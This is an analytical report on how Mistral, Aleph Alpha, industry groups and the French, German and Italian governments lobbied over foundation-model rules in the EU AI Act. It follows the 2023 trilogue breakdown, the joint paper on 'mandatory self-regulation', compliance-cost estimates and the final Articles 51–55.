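Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Affairs Minister Volker Wissing, among others. In August, Andrulis was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg, outside Berlin, where he met the whole government. These details come from Corporate Europe Observatory's account of the joint research.

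According to the same organisation, Google had ten AI-related meetings with European commissioners and their staff in 2023, the most of any corporate lobbyist in Brussels. That figure is not directly comparable, because it covers the Commission rather than a national government. A fairer comparison would be between Aleph Alpha and SAP, Siemens or Microsoft in Berlin, but the article has no such figures. It also does not give the subject of each meeting, and some may have been about funding, public contracts or the economic promise of AI, all of which interested the economy ministry.

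Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Aleph Alpha, in lobby papers obtained by LobbyControl, insisted that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. It adds that the German government picked up this point. Wissing said much the same in public in autumn 2023.

He could have heard the argument in many places, since OpenAI had made it to the EU just before releasing ChatGPT, as had Microsoft and European business groups. But Aleph Alpha was a German company that claimed to need the policy, so a minister who made the request on its behalf sounded like he was pursuing industrial policy rather than helping an American giant like Microsoft. This is a plausible way for a small company to have had a large effect, although neither the meeting count nor the papers can show whether Germany would have taken a different position without it.

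### What the companies asked for

The open letter of June 2023 was the most public statement of the case against Article 28b. O started it with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture capital firm La Famiglia. About 150 European companies signed. They warned that the AI Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty", according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

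The signatories argued that companies developing and using foundation models would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", which would stifle innovation and open a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States. The argument depends on the rules burdening Europe more than America, which is not obvious because Article 28b applied to any company that placed a model on the EU market, wherever it was based. The argument is stronger when applied to small companies, since a large company can spread the cost of documents and tests over far more revenue.

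O went further on Mistral's behalf, writing that the text of the foundation-model rules "de facto prohibits the emergence of European" large language models, as quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. Article 28b did not legally prohibit them. The claim could be true in practice only if compliance cost too much for a company with €105 million and eighteen employees, and O's quoted remarks include no estimate of that cost.

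Mensch told the inquiry in 2026, when Mistral had 1,000 employees, that five of them worked on compliance, which he said was tiresome but manageable for a company of that size. In autumn 2023, a team of five would have been more than a quarter of the staff. This comparison overstates the burden of the AI Act, because the team also handles data protection and copyright law and deals with separate authorities in each member state. Even so, work that Google would hardly notice could have taken up a large part of a new company's time. Mensch concluded that regulation favours big companies, however good its intention.

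O also objected on principle. Using an example he credited to the computer scientist Luc Julia, he told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that nobody regulates hammers, although the law forbids hitting someone with one. He said a powerful model might likewise serve weather forecasters, drug researchers or someone looking for cat videos, and it made no sense to regulate it without considering how it was used. Chatelain answered that a hammer does not decide where to strike, whereas algorithms choose what people see.

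Her reply was about online platforms, but it points to a weakness in the comparison. A buyer can judge how dangerous a hammer is because what it can do is obvious and nearly the same in every shop. A company that buys access to a language model often has no way to judge the model's dangers, and a rule about misuse would not help it judge them.

O said he would accept heavy obligations on a developer that worked in a risky field or had so many users that it shaped the market, as in the EU's law on platforms. He rejected a rule triggered by the technology alone, whatever the size of the company. A threshold based on users would have suited Mistral well in 2023. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months, according to the BMWK briefing, while Mistral was only beginning to release models. The proposal is still reasonable, since a widely used product can do more harm, though it would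 miss a dangerous model with few users.

American companies were also sending governments requests at the time, some less sweeping than Aleph Alpha's. In early September 2023, Google asked member states for rules "only on the most capable foundation models", and only where customers put them to high-risk uses. Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's, but wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of articles. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained these papers through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government.

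A company of eighteen people could not have produced amendments on Meta's scale. Mensch complained in 2026 that American companies win such contests because they have many more lobbyists in Brussels. In 2023, however, Mistral and Aleph Alpha could reach ministers whose votes decided the Council's position. If those ministers were prepared to reject the foundation-model rules entirely, the companies did not need to supply wording for each article.

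### The three governments meet in Rome

In October 2023 ministers from France, Germany and Italy met in Rome with diplomats and technology industry representatives to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Habeck told the meeting that Europe's future competitiveness "depends crucially" on whether it succeeds in developing AI in Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory reports. Afterwards he said publicly, "We need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI."

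Corporate Europe Observatory presents the meeting as the culmination of the start-ups' lobbying and says that Habeck sounded like "a tech spokesperson", but it does not report that either start-up organised the meeting or took part in it. Habeck's statement also left room for some duties on developers, because he called for regulation that included general-purpose AI. He had worried about Germany's position in large models since at least February, when he raised the subject with the heads of the country's biggest listed companies, according to the BMWK briefing.

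The meeting shows that the three governments were coordinating before they wrote their joint paper, and that they treated foundation-model regulation as part of industrial policy.

### Breton's rebuke and the companies' answers

The sharpest official criticism of Mistral came from Thierry Breton, a Frenchman who was then the EU commissioner for the internal market. In remarks carried by mitk.am, he said in the last weeks of the negotiations that it was normal for Mistral to lobby, but that nobody should be fooled, as the company was defending its business and not the common interest. Breton was not a neutral judge, since his own part of the Commission had drafted the law. But his point is fair as far as it goes, because a company's claim that a rule would ruin it is only about that company. Whether Europe as a whole would be worse off without Mistral was a separate question, and the French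 government had already taken a view on it by investing in the company.

Some members of the European Parliament accused O of a conflict of interest. A person from the private sector who had followed Mistral's early days told Herrero that O absorbed criticism while Mensch grew into his job as chief executive.

O played down the company's role when he testified, saying that Mistral had expressed its "scepticism" about regulating the technology itself during an enormous debate. That is a mild description of a campaign in which he had called the rules a de facto prohibition. He also left out how useful the campaign was to others. Bertuzzi reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (2024) that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft during part of the same period. The two companies announced the partnership in February 2024.

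At an event in California on 17 November 2026, an interviewer introduced Mistral as a kind of personal project of Macron's. Mensch replied, "Nous ne sommes pas un projet personnel de Macron," according to Boursorama's *"Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026). He said that the company had simply grown quickly in France while Macron was president. He also said that Macron's support had been very useful, and compared it to the American president's promotion of American technology around the world.

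## The breakdown of talks and the joint paper, October to November 2023

When the economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met in Rome on 30 October 2023, negotiators in Brussels seemed close to settling how the AI Act would treat foundation models. Within two weeks the three governments had rejected the emerging deal, and the Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting.

### The tiered approach gains ground

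The deal rested on a tiered approach, which Spain, as chair of the Council, set out in a report before the fourth trilogue on 24 October. All foundation models would meet some transparency requirements and "very capable" ones would meet more, according to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The Forum issued this statement with the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic on the day of the trilogue, so Aleph Alpha was following the wording closely two weeks before the German government objected.

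The tiers addressed a fair complaint about the Parliament's Article 28b, that it made no allowance for small companies. The heaviest duties would now apply to the models with the greatest effect on society, and Taylor Wessing expected most of those models to come from companies outside Europe. After the October trilogue, the Parliament dropped its demand for uniform rules.

The two sides still disagreed about who would decide which models belonged in the upper tier. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament wanted them in the Act itself, where it would have a vote.

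In a plan of 7 November, Spain also proposed giving the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce some of the duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Under the plan, the Commission could have required a developer to give it access to a model, and it would have had to use adversarial evaluations for "high-impact" models. Mangin's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports that Spain wanted to abolish exemptions for models with freely available source code as well. Mistral had a direct interest in that point because it had released its first model openly.

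### The walkout of 10 November

National officials raised the objections on 9 November in the Council's working party on telecommunications, a technical committee. Some of them opposed any rules on foundation models, and Taylor Wessing names Germany, France and Italy as the main objectors. But IAPP mentioned only France and Germany, and Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described French opposition that had gained German and Italian support. These accounts are second-hand because the meeting was closed, but they suggest that France moved first.

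The next day, a Friday, the Spanish negotiators met the Parliament's team for a technical trilogue on foundation models, no longer knowing what the Council would accept. Table.Media reported that the Parliament's representatives left the room together because Spain had no clear mandate. Taylor Wessing says they left two hours early, but the firm dates the walkout to 9 November and seems to have merged the two meetings.

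Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, attended the meeting. He told IAPP that when he left, he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday, he again thought the odds of finishing the law before the European elections were even.

Two other disputes were still open, over police use of remote biometric identification in public places and over how to divide enforcement between Brussels and national authorities. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading the work, said that the three problems were linked and had to be solved in parallel, and that foundation models were the hardest. According to Mangin, the negotiators had already agreed on the duties of companies supplying high-risk systems, on the penalties and on regulatory "sandboxes" for trying out new products under supervision.

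The Parliament was trying to end the deadlock before the joint paper appeared. On 15 November its other lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, suggested moving the rules on foundation models out of the text and leaving them to a future EU body and to implementing acts. He added that delegating was "not the desired scenario", Agence Europe reported.

BDI and MEDEF, the main German and French industry associations, opposed the two-tier approach in a letter to the negotiators, which Table.Media reported on 17 November. The three governments took the same position in the paper they circulated on 18 November.

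### The joint paper, point by point

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* is a list of short statements. One of them repeats language from the Rome meeting's communiqué almost word for word. In both texts, the governments call for "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". The communiqué, reproduced in the Italian Embassy in Paris's *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, was issued in the names of the economy ministers Adolfo Urso, Robert Habeck and Bruno Le Maire. In it, they also welcomed plans for a European consortium to develop foundation models.

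The governments began by welcoming the Commission's original proposal and accepting the need for comprehensive regulation of AI systems. They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the inherent risks lie in applications. Habeck had already said in Rome that the law should set rules "where specific risks arise in application".

They then separated models from general-purpose AI systems, and said that rules on systems seemed more in line with the Act's risk-based approach. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, gives the example that the law would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. OpenAI made both, so the law would still have applied to it through the app. The distinction would matter more if, for example, a bank paid for access to GPT-4 and built a loan adviser with it.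 The bank would then have the duties under the Act, and OpenAI would have none for the model.

The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for the models themselves. Nobody had yet tried rules like Article 28b. Even The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which recommends tougher binding rules than those then under negotiation, notes that no technical standards existed for Article 28b, so a developer could not have looked up what an "appropriate" level of safety meant.

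The governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct "in the meantime", a phrase that leaves room for binding rules later. The codes could draw on the principles the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process and on Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged companies to adopt voluntary codes. The governments then rejected a two-tier approach for foundation models in a single sentence, without giving a reason.

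The compulsory part was the model card, which a developer would write and make available for each foundation model. It would explain how the model worked, what it could do and what its limits were. As examples of what a card could include, the governments listed the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They took these examples from what developers were already publishing, and asked only for "some level of transparency and security".

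This was much less than Article 28b, which also required developers to reduce risks, check their training data and summarise the copyrighted material in it. It was still more than some companies disclosed at the time. Aleph Alpha, which scored five out of 48 in the Stanford comparison, would probably have had to publish more.

Finally, the governments wrote that an AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards, but they did not commit to either.

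### How the scheme would have dealt with a breach

If a developer had released a model with a card that left out its security test results, the joint paper's proposal would have worked roughly as follows.

1. A company notices the omission and reports it to the governance body. The governments wanted an easy reporting channel for companies, and did not mention researchers or the public.
2. The body makes the suspected violation public.
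3. The developer can correct the card, and the matter presumably ends there.
4. If the developer does nothing, it still pays no fine, because no sanctions apply during an observation period. The governments said that this period would have a defined length, but not what the length would be.
5. After the period, officials consider whether developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and left the breaches uncorrected despite reports. If so, they analyse the failures and assess the likely impact of possible remedies.
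6. Only then "could" the EU set up a system of sanctions.

The last step would probably have required new legislation, unless the Act already gave someone the power to take it. Penalties do not normally apply to conduct that predates them, so the developer in the example would probably never have faced a penalty for its first omission.

Only breaches of transparency requirements counted towards sanctions. If a developer's tests showed that criminals could easily misuse a model, it could have published this finding in the model card, released the model anyway and still fully met the transparency requirement. The governments did say that the codes should protect models against abuse, but a failure to protect them would not have led to step 5.

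Until then, the only penalty was bad publicity. This could have hurt a company like Aleph Alpha, which needed the trust of businesses and public authorities, more than an established developer whose customers had few alternatives.

### Why critics saw a contradiction

Critics saw "mandatory self-regulation" as a contradiction in terms. Bareis (2023) asked in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* how a rule could be mandatory with no mechanism to enforce it or punish a breach. He thought the proposal amounted to a declaration of "lofty ethical principles" with no external check. That goes too far, since the governance body might have checked the cards and was supposed to publicise suspected violations. But his main objection holds for the scheme's first years, when a developer could have refused to publish a card and faced only bad publicity.

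The press was unsure what would be compulsory. A Reuters report carried by Euronews described voluntary commitments that would bind the companies that signed up, whereas the paper would require a model card for every foundation model. The governments may have meant a compulsory card within a voluntary code, but they did not explain who would write the code, whether a developer could decline to join it, or which legal provision would make the card compulsory.

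The proposal is contradictory in substance as well as in name. A compulsory model card regulates the technology, because the developer must write one however the model is used. By proposing it, the three governments conceded that the EU could reasonably require something of developers as such. Axel Voss made a similar point when he rejected the proposal. Even minimum standards for self-regulation, he wrote in a post quoted by Meyer, would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". On his reading, the two sides disagreed about how much to require and who would enforce it.

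The observation period is easier to defend. Nobody knew in 2023 which tests were best at identifying dangerous models, and a regulator could have learned a lot by watching developers for a year or two before imposing fines. This is a good reason to go slowly on testing methods, but a poor reason to delay penalties for missing documents.

### Does the risk lie in the use?

Bareis answered the governments' main argument by describing how the same foundation model may underlie products for detecting cancer, teaching pupils and assessing loan applicants. A security gap or bias in the model can pass into all of them. Under the joint paper, each firm that built one of these products would have had to find the flaw separately.

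The governments could have replied, correctly, that the firm building a product has to test it anyway, because a flaw may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A wrong date matters less in a generated poem than in a patient's record. But this is a reason to test both the model and the product. Bareis overstates his own case when he writes that the proposal would shift "all" compliance and liability costs onto the companies, agencies and other users downstream. Developers would still have had to write model cards, and many of them also sold systems that the Act covered.

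Moving the rules from models to systems also left the problem of intended purpose unsolved. The governments wanted European standards to support their approach under the "new legislative framework", the EU's general method of regulating product safety. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that this method requires a product to have an intended purpose. The article also calls a fixed list of prohibited and high-risk uses too static for models that keep taking on new tasks. Most of this applies equally to general-purpose systems, since ChatGPT has about as many possible purposes as GPT-4.

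Opponents of the rules also claimed that no other product is regulated at the level of the model. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, calls this unconvincing and points out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. A model that businesses pay to use is a product in its own right, even if consumers never see it.

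Copyright is the clearest exception to the claim that the risks lie in the application. If a developer trains a model on novels without permission, any harm to the novelists begins in training, before the model is used for anything. Meyer reports that Europe's creative industries wanted rules on foundation models, largely to make developers reveal where their training data came from.

### What compliance would have cost

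In their open letter of June 2023, more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's rules could drive innovative companies abroad and lead investors to withdraw from European foundation models, according to Fortune (2023). Industry associations repeated the warning in November. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) noted that only 8% of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75% by 2030, and that barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns", private companies worth over a billion dollars, came from the EU. The associations asked legislators not to "regulate them out of existence before they get a chance to scale", as quoted in ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*.

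Europe was behind on these figures, but the AI Act cannot have been the cause because none of it was yet in force. Investors were also still funding European AI companies. Mistral raised €105 million in the weeks around the Parliament's vote on Article 28b, and Aleph Alpha announced its $500 million in the same month as the joint paper. Some investors may have been betting that the governments would soften the rules.

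None of the industry statements estimated the cost of compliance. The Future Society tried to in December 2023, using the Parliament's Article 28b because it was the most demanding version under discussion. Its memo compares compliance costs to the total investment needed to build a model. The compliance costs in the table are the sum of the costs of internal evaluation, external evaluation, and documentation with quality management.

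| Training compute | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest model in the table, internal evaluation would cost €362,500. The Future Society assumed the developer would add two research scientists and three legal or operations staff, all working full-time for three months on San Francisco salaries. An external evaluation would cost about €101,000, including experts at $3,000 a day, the developer's own support staff and an allowance for a 10% chance of failing and having to repeat it. Documentation and quality management would cost a flat €360,000, a figure based mainly on the Commission's earlier estimates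 for high-risk systems.

Several of these assumptions push the estimate up. San Francisco salaries were usually two to three times European ones, according to the memo, and the five people were in addition to the testers leading companies already employed. The memo also assumes that the largest models have a 90% chance of failing their first external evaluation.

Other assumptions make the burden look smaller. The investment figure assumes that the developer buys its own chips, though start-ups often rent computing power. It also includes €41 million a year in wages, which The Future Society derived from half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. At 10^24 FLOP, wages make up about two-thirds of the total. Without them, the same compliance work would cost just over 4% of the investment.

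The memo covers only models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP. It lists six companies at or above that level (Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI), none of them European. Its main conclusion, that the costs were "negligible", therefore does not apply directly to Mistral or Aleph Alpha, the companies whose survival was in dispute.

By a rough calculation, the memo's lowest cost, about €824,000, would have been less than 1% of Mistral's first €105 million and about 3% of the €28 million in venture capital that Aleph Alpha had in April 2023. Five models a year would have cost five times as much. For a small model that took €5 million to build, the cost would have been about 16% of the investment, which is a serious expense for a start-up but far from a "de facto" ban.

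The memo leaves out some of what Article 28b required, including data governance and the summary of copyrighted training material. It also omits liability, which the executives had complained about separately, and the cost of releasing a model later than a competitor. The Future Society called its estimate preliminary and its calculations back-of-the-envelope.

The cost argument is even weaker against the tiered approach, the plan the three governments were actually rejecting. The evaluations and audits would have applied to the most powerful models, and the memo lists only two private developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI and (unconfirmed) Inflection. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have had to write documentation and respect copyright. The governments were themselves proposing documentation, in the form of model cards.

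### Would lighter duties have hurt small European providers?

The Reuters report carried by Euronews gives one reason why France, Germany and Italy opposed the tiers, even if the tiers spared European start-ups. The three governments argued that stricter rules for large American providers alone would seem to favour smaller European ones, but could reduce trust in the European companies and drive away their customers. They therefore wanted the rules to bind all providers.

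This argument does not appear in the joint paper. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* repeats it but relies on Reuters, which is therefore the only source. Reuters also wrongly says that the Parliament had proposed in June to bind only the major providers at first. Article 28b covered every foundation model, and Spain proposed the tiers in October.

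The worry is reasonable, since a hospital might well prefer a model that had passed an official audit to one that the law had exempted. But a tiered law would not have stopped a small company from volunteering for the same tests. The argument also depends on customers valuing compliance, which makes the rules look less ruinous than the industry letters suggested.

The concern about trust was a reason to favour binding duties for all developers, which the Parliament had wanted in June. The governments instead chose the same light duties for all, under which a hospital would have learned equally little about every supplier. They may also have opposed the tiers because a company that hopes to catch up with OpenAI hopes to reach the upper tier, so even a distant threshold is a future burden. BDI and MEDEF had just objected to the tiers too, and France and Germany would have been reluctant to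 ignore them.

### The firms that build on other companies' models

Most European software companies would never train a foundation model. They would buy access to one and build on it, so they wanted the developer to do as much of the compliance work as possible. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which says it represents more than 45,000 enterprises, had asked for this before ChatGPT existed. Its paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* proposed that providers of cutting-edge systems carry "a fair share of the burden" and make their systems conform to European requirements as far as possible before sale.

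The European DIGITAL SME Alliance returned to the subject just before the trilogue of 6 December 2023. Its *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* called for an independent third party to assess the models of large, dominant providers, arguing that these providers would otherwise shift responsibility for compliance to their customers, especially small ones. In another statement, quoted in Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*, the Alliance said that such assessments would deal with compliance "at the source", where most risks to safety and fundamental rights arise. DW reported its warning that self-regulation could leave small companies with high costs and legal uncertainty, and so discourage them from using AI.

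The Alliance agreed with the three governments on more than opponents of the joint paper suggested when they cited it as an ally. It welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop foundation models. Its president, Oliver Grün, said the law should essentially regulate applications according to risk, and models only "if they dominate the market". The Alliance proposed to identify dominant models by computing power and by the number of end users and business users.

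This position was close to the tiered approach and spared Mistral and Aleph Alpha. It undermines the governments' claim to be defending European business in general, because start-ups that trained models wanted fewer duties on developers, while many companies that bought models wanted more, at least for the largest suppliers. The joint paper served the very few start-ups that trained models. It also served American developers by sparing them the upper tier.

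### The Commission's compromise and the failed talks of 27 November

The Parliament reacted angrily to the joint paper. "This is a declaration of war," one of its officials told Euractiv anonymously. On 20 November the Spanish presidency said only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement, while the MEPs following the file for their political groups called off a meeting, according to Table.Media. Other member states, which Meyer does not name, had joined the Parliament in pushing for rules on foundation models.

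The Commission had circulated its compromise the day before. The text kept two tiers of rules but lightened both. All developers would document their models in model cards, much as the three governments had suggested, and developers of models that posed a systemic risk would face additional monitoring. Computing power would initially be the criterion for systemic risk. Non-binding codes of practice would explain how to comply. Taylor Wessing found no mention of sanctions in the text. The negotiators discussed the draft on 21 November without agreeing, but they worked from it from then on.

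National officials met again on 23 November to look for a common position, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* had announced. The Council's and the Parliament's teams met on 27 November but still made no progress on foundation models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that the MEPs would accept a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic obligations, such as giving technical information to companies that build on a model. For models with systemic risks, they wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. They suggested that a new EU AI Office might evaluate the models, and they were willing to exempt models used in fundamental research. Spain replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

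The Parliament had by then given up most of Article 28b for ordinary models, while the three governments had made no visible concession. Spain, which spoke for the Council, had little choice but to defend their position.

On 27 November, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments to stop delaying the talks. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that she called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy" that technology companies had promoted for years. Most of the harms she listed came from the use of AI in policing, welfare and border control, and the joint paper did not seek to change the rules on those uses. She still had reason to worry, because a deadlock over foundation models could have prevented the whole law from passing.

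On 26 November Atomium, described by Euronews (2023) as a European organisation for science media and democracy, wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, blaming their governments' "pushback" for putting the regulation at risk. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), dated the same day and apparently part of the same campaign, accuses the three of representing "non-European interests". The accusation makes some sense, given how much American developers stood to gain, but the governments' concern for Mistral and Aleph Alpha was well documented. On 28 November AI experts warned the German government, in a letter quoted by Bareis, that a weakened or failed AI Act would be "a historic failure".

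Six technology industry organisations, including the software association BSA and the computer and communications industry group CCIA, wrote to the negotiators on 27 November. According to Agence Europe, they complained that definitions were unclear, opposed extra rules on copyrighted training data and asked for "co-regulation" that took account of international talks.

On 28 November Spain sent the member states' ambassadors a new draft in a Council of the EU note. The draft contained binding duties, despite what Spain's negotiators had told the Parliament the day before. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it, keep technical documentation, inform companies that built on it, set a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content and make generated material detectable as artificial. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess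 and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber-attack. A developer could show compliance by following an approved code of practice or by other adequate means.

Under the draft, the law set the duties and the code was one way of meeting them, whereas in the joint paper the code came first and any legal penalty might follow years later. But Spain had also moved towards the objectors. It called the duties "very limited", planned to mention model cards in a recital, and asked whether governments would accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Three weeks earlier, it had wanted to abolish such exemptions.

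The upper tier had become very small. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure in the final Act. The Future Society counted no model above that level and estimated GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of it. The second test was reach, which the draft presumed to be significant if a model had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The wording left some doubt about whether a model had to meet one test or both. If it had to meet both, no model at the time would have been presumed to qualify, although the AI Office could still have designated one.

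The ambassadors were due to discuss foundation models on Friday 1 December, five days before the last planned trilogue. France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

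## The final compromise, December 2023 to August 2024

France, Germany and Italy had lost or given up part of their argument before the last planned trilogue opened on 6 December 2023. Their joint paper had rejected a stricter second tier of rules for the most capable foundation models, but on 29 November and 1 December the member states' ambassadors gave Spain a revised mandate that included such a tier, starting at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. These details come from the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a note that Belgium, which chaired the Council after Spain, wrote for the ambassadors in January. The note does not record how each government voted on the mandate.

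### What the negotiators settled in December

A draft dated 6 December, the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), had a separate title for general-purpose models, which began with rules for deciding which of them posed systemic risk. Euractiv reported the next day that the negotiators had agreed on the rules for models and were arguing about law enforcement. They were still talking on Friday 8 December, after 32 hours, and had not finished the list of banned practices, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. Police use of facial recognition took longer to settle than foundation models, which had caused the walkout in November.

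They reached a deal that night. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* credits the tiered approach with ending the impasse, but the Parliament had already accepted tiers in October. The Council was the side that had changed its position since November, when Spain's negotiators had said they would not go beyond codes of conduct.

The two sides set the threshold for the upper tier at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Council's figure but higher than the Parliament had first wanted. Spain's November draft had included a second threshold, based on the number of business users. In the final text, that number became one of several criteria the Commission may consider when it places a model in the upper tier on its own initiative.

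The negotiators also had to settle how the Commission could change the threshold later. The Council's mandate relied on implementing acts, on which the Parliament has no vote. The final text requires delegated acts, which either the Parliament or the Council can block. According to the Belgian note, this was a legal correction, because EU law allowed no other method. It may therefore not have been a concession to the Parliament.

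### Which models belong in the upper tier

Articles 51 to 56 of the final Act cover general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

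artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* gives a broad list of the systemic risks the law has in mind. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious harm to public health, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital adds that these risks grow with a model's capabilities and its reach.

Training compute measures neither of those directly, but a developer can calculate it before the model is finished, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. Under Recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold is an initial one that officials should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement with benchmarks of what models can do.

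Björn Ommer, a computer scientist in Munich who helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, was uneasy about the method. At a press briefing in January 2024, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), he pointed out that a foundation model above a certain size counts as critical by definition, whatever people do with it. The joint paper had raised the same objection, which has some force for a large model with harmless uses, but the Act allows for that case. Under Article 52, a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission and can then argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

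The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission also mentions the number of users and the model's access to tools.

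### Duties on every developer

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models, which in practice means the companies that develop them and put them on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, each of them has four main duties:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model, covering how it was trained and tested and the results of its evaluation, and give this to the authorities on request.
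- It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the new body within the Commission that supervises these models.

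Suppose a small firm wants to use someone else's model to build a tool for screening job applicants. Under the second duty, the firm can learn the model's weaknesses from its developer before selling the tool. The firm still has to carry out its own checks on the tool, which counts as a high-risk system.

The joint paper had tried to separate models from the systems built on them. Under the final Act, a company cannot avoid the duties on its model by selling only a chatbot built on it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer that sells a product containing its own model has also placed that model on the market. A model given away for free also counts as placed on the market. The firm also thinks a company that fine-tunes an existing model into a new one would probably count as the new model's provider.

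The training summary is less demanding than many developers had feared. Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder, said at the same January briefing that a developer with 20 billion data points would not have to check each one for copyright and could instead describe the datasets it had used. According to the Belgian note, the summary should be general rather than technically detailed and should take account of trade secrets.

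Article 54 adds that developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from its first two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it.

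Exempt open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's parameters does not reveal which books or images it was trained on. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

Ommer thought the second limit left a difficult problem unsolved. Openness lets researchers inspect a model, which is why many of them had asked the Commission for an exemption, but it also lets anyone misuse a powerful one. The Act puts caution ahead of openness for models in the upper tier. But developers of open models have difficulty carrying out some of the upper-tier duties, because they cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

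The exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first model openly and had only a handful of staff to write documentation.

### Extra duties on models with systemic risk

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets further duties for developers in the upper tier. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from developing, selling or using it. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attack.

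Article 55 imposes a duty to reduce risk but does not state how much risk may remain, or what a developer must do if it cannot reduce it enough. The law therefore does not set a capability limit, although regulators could interpret the duty strictly.

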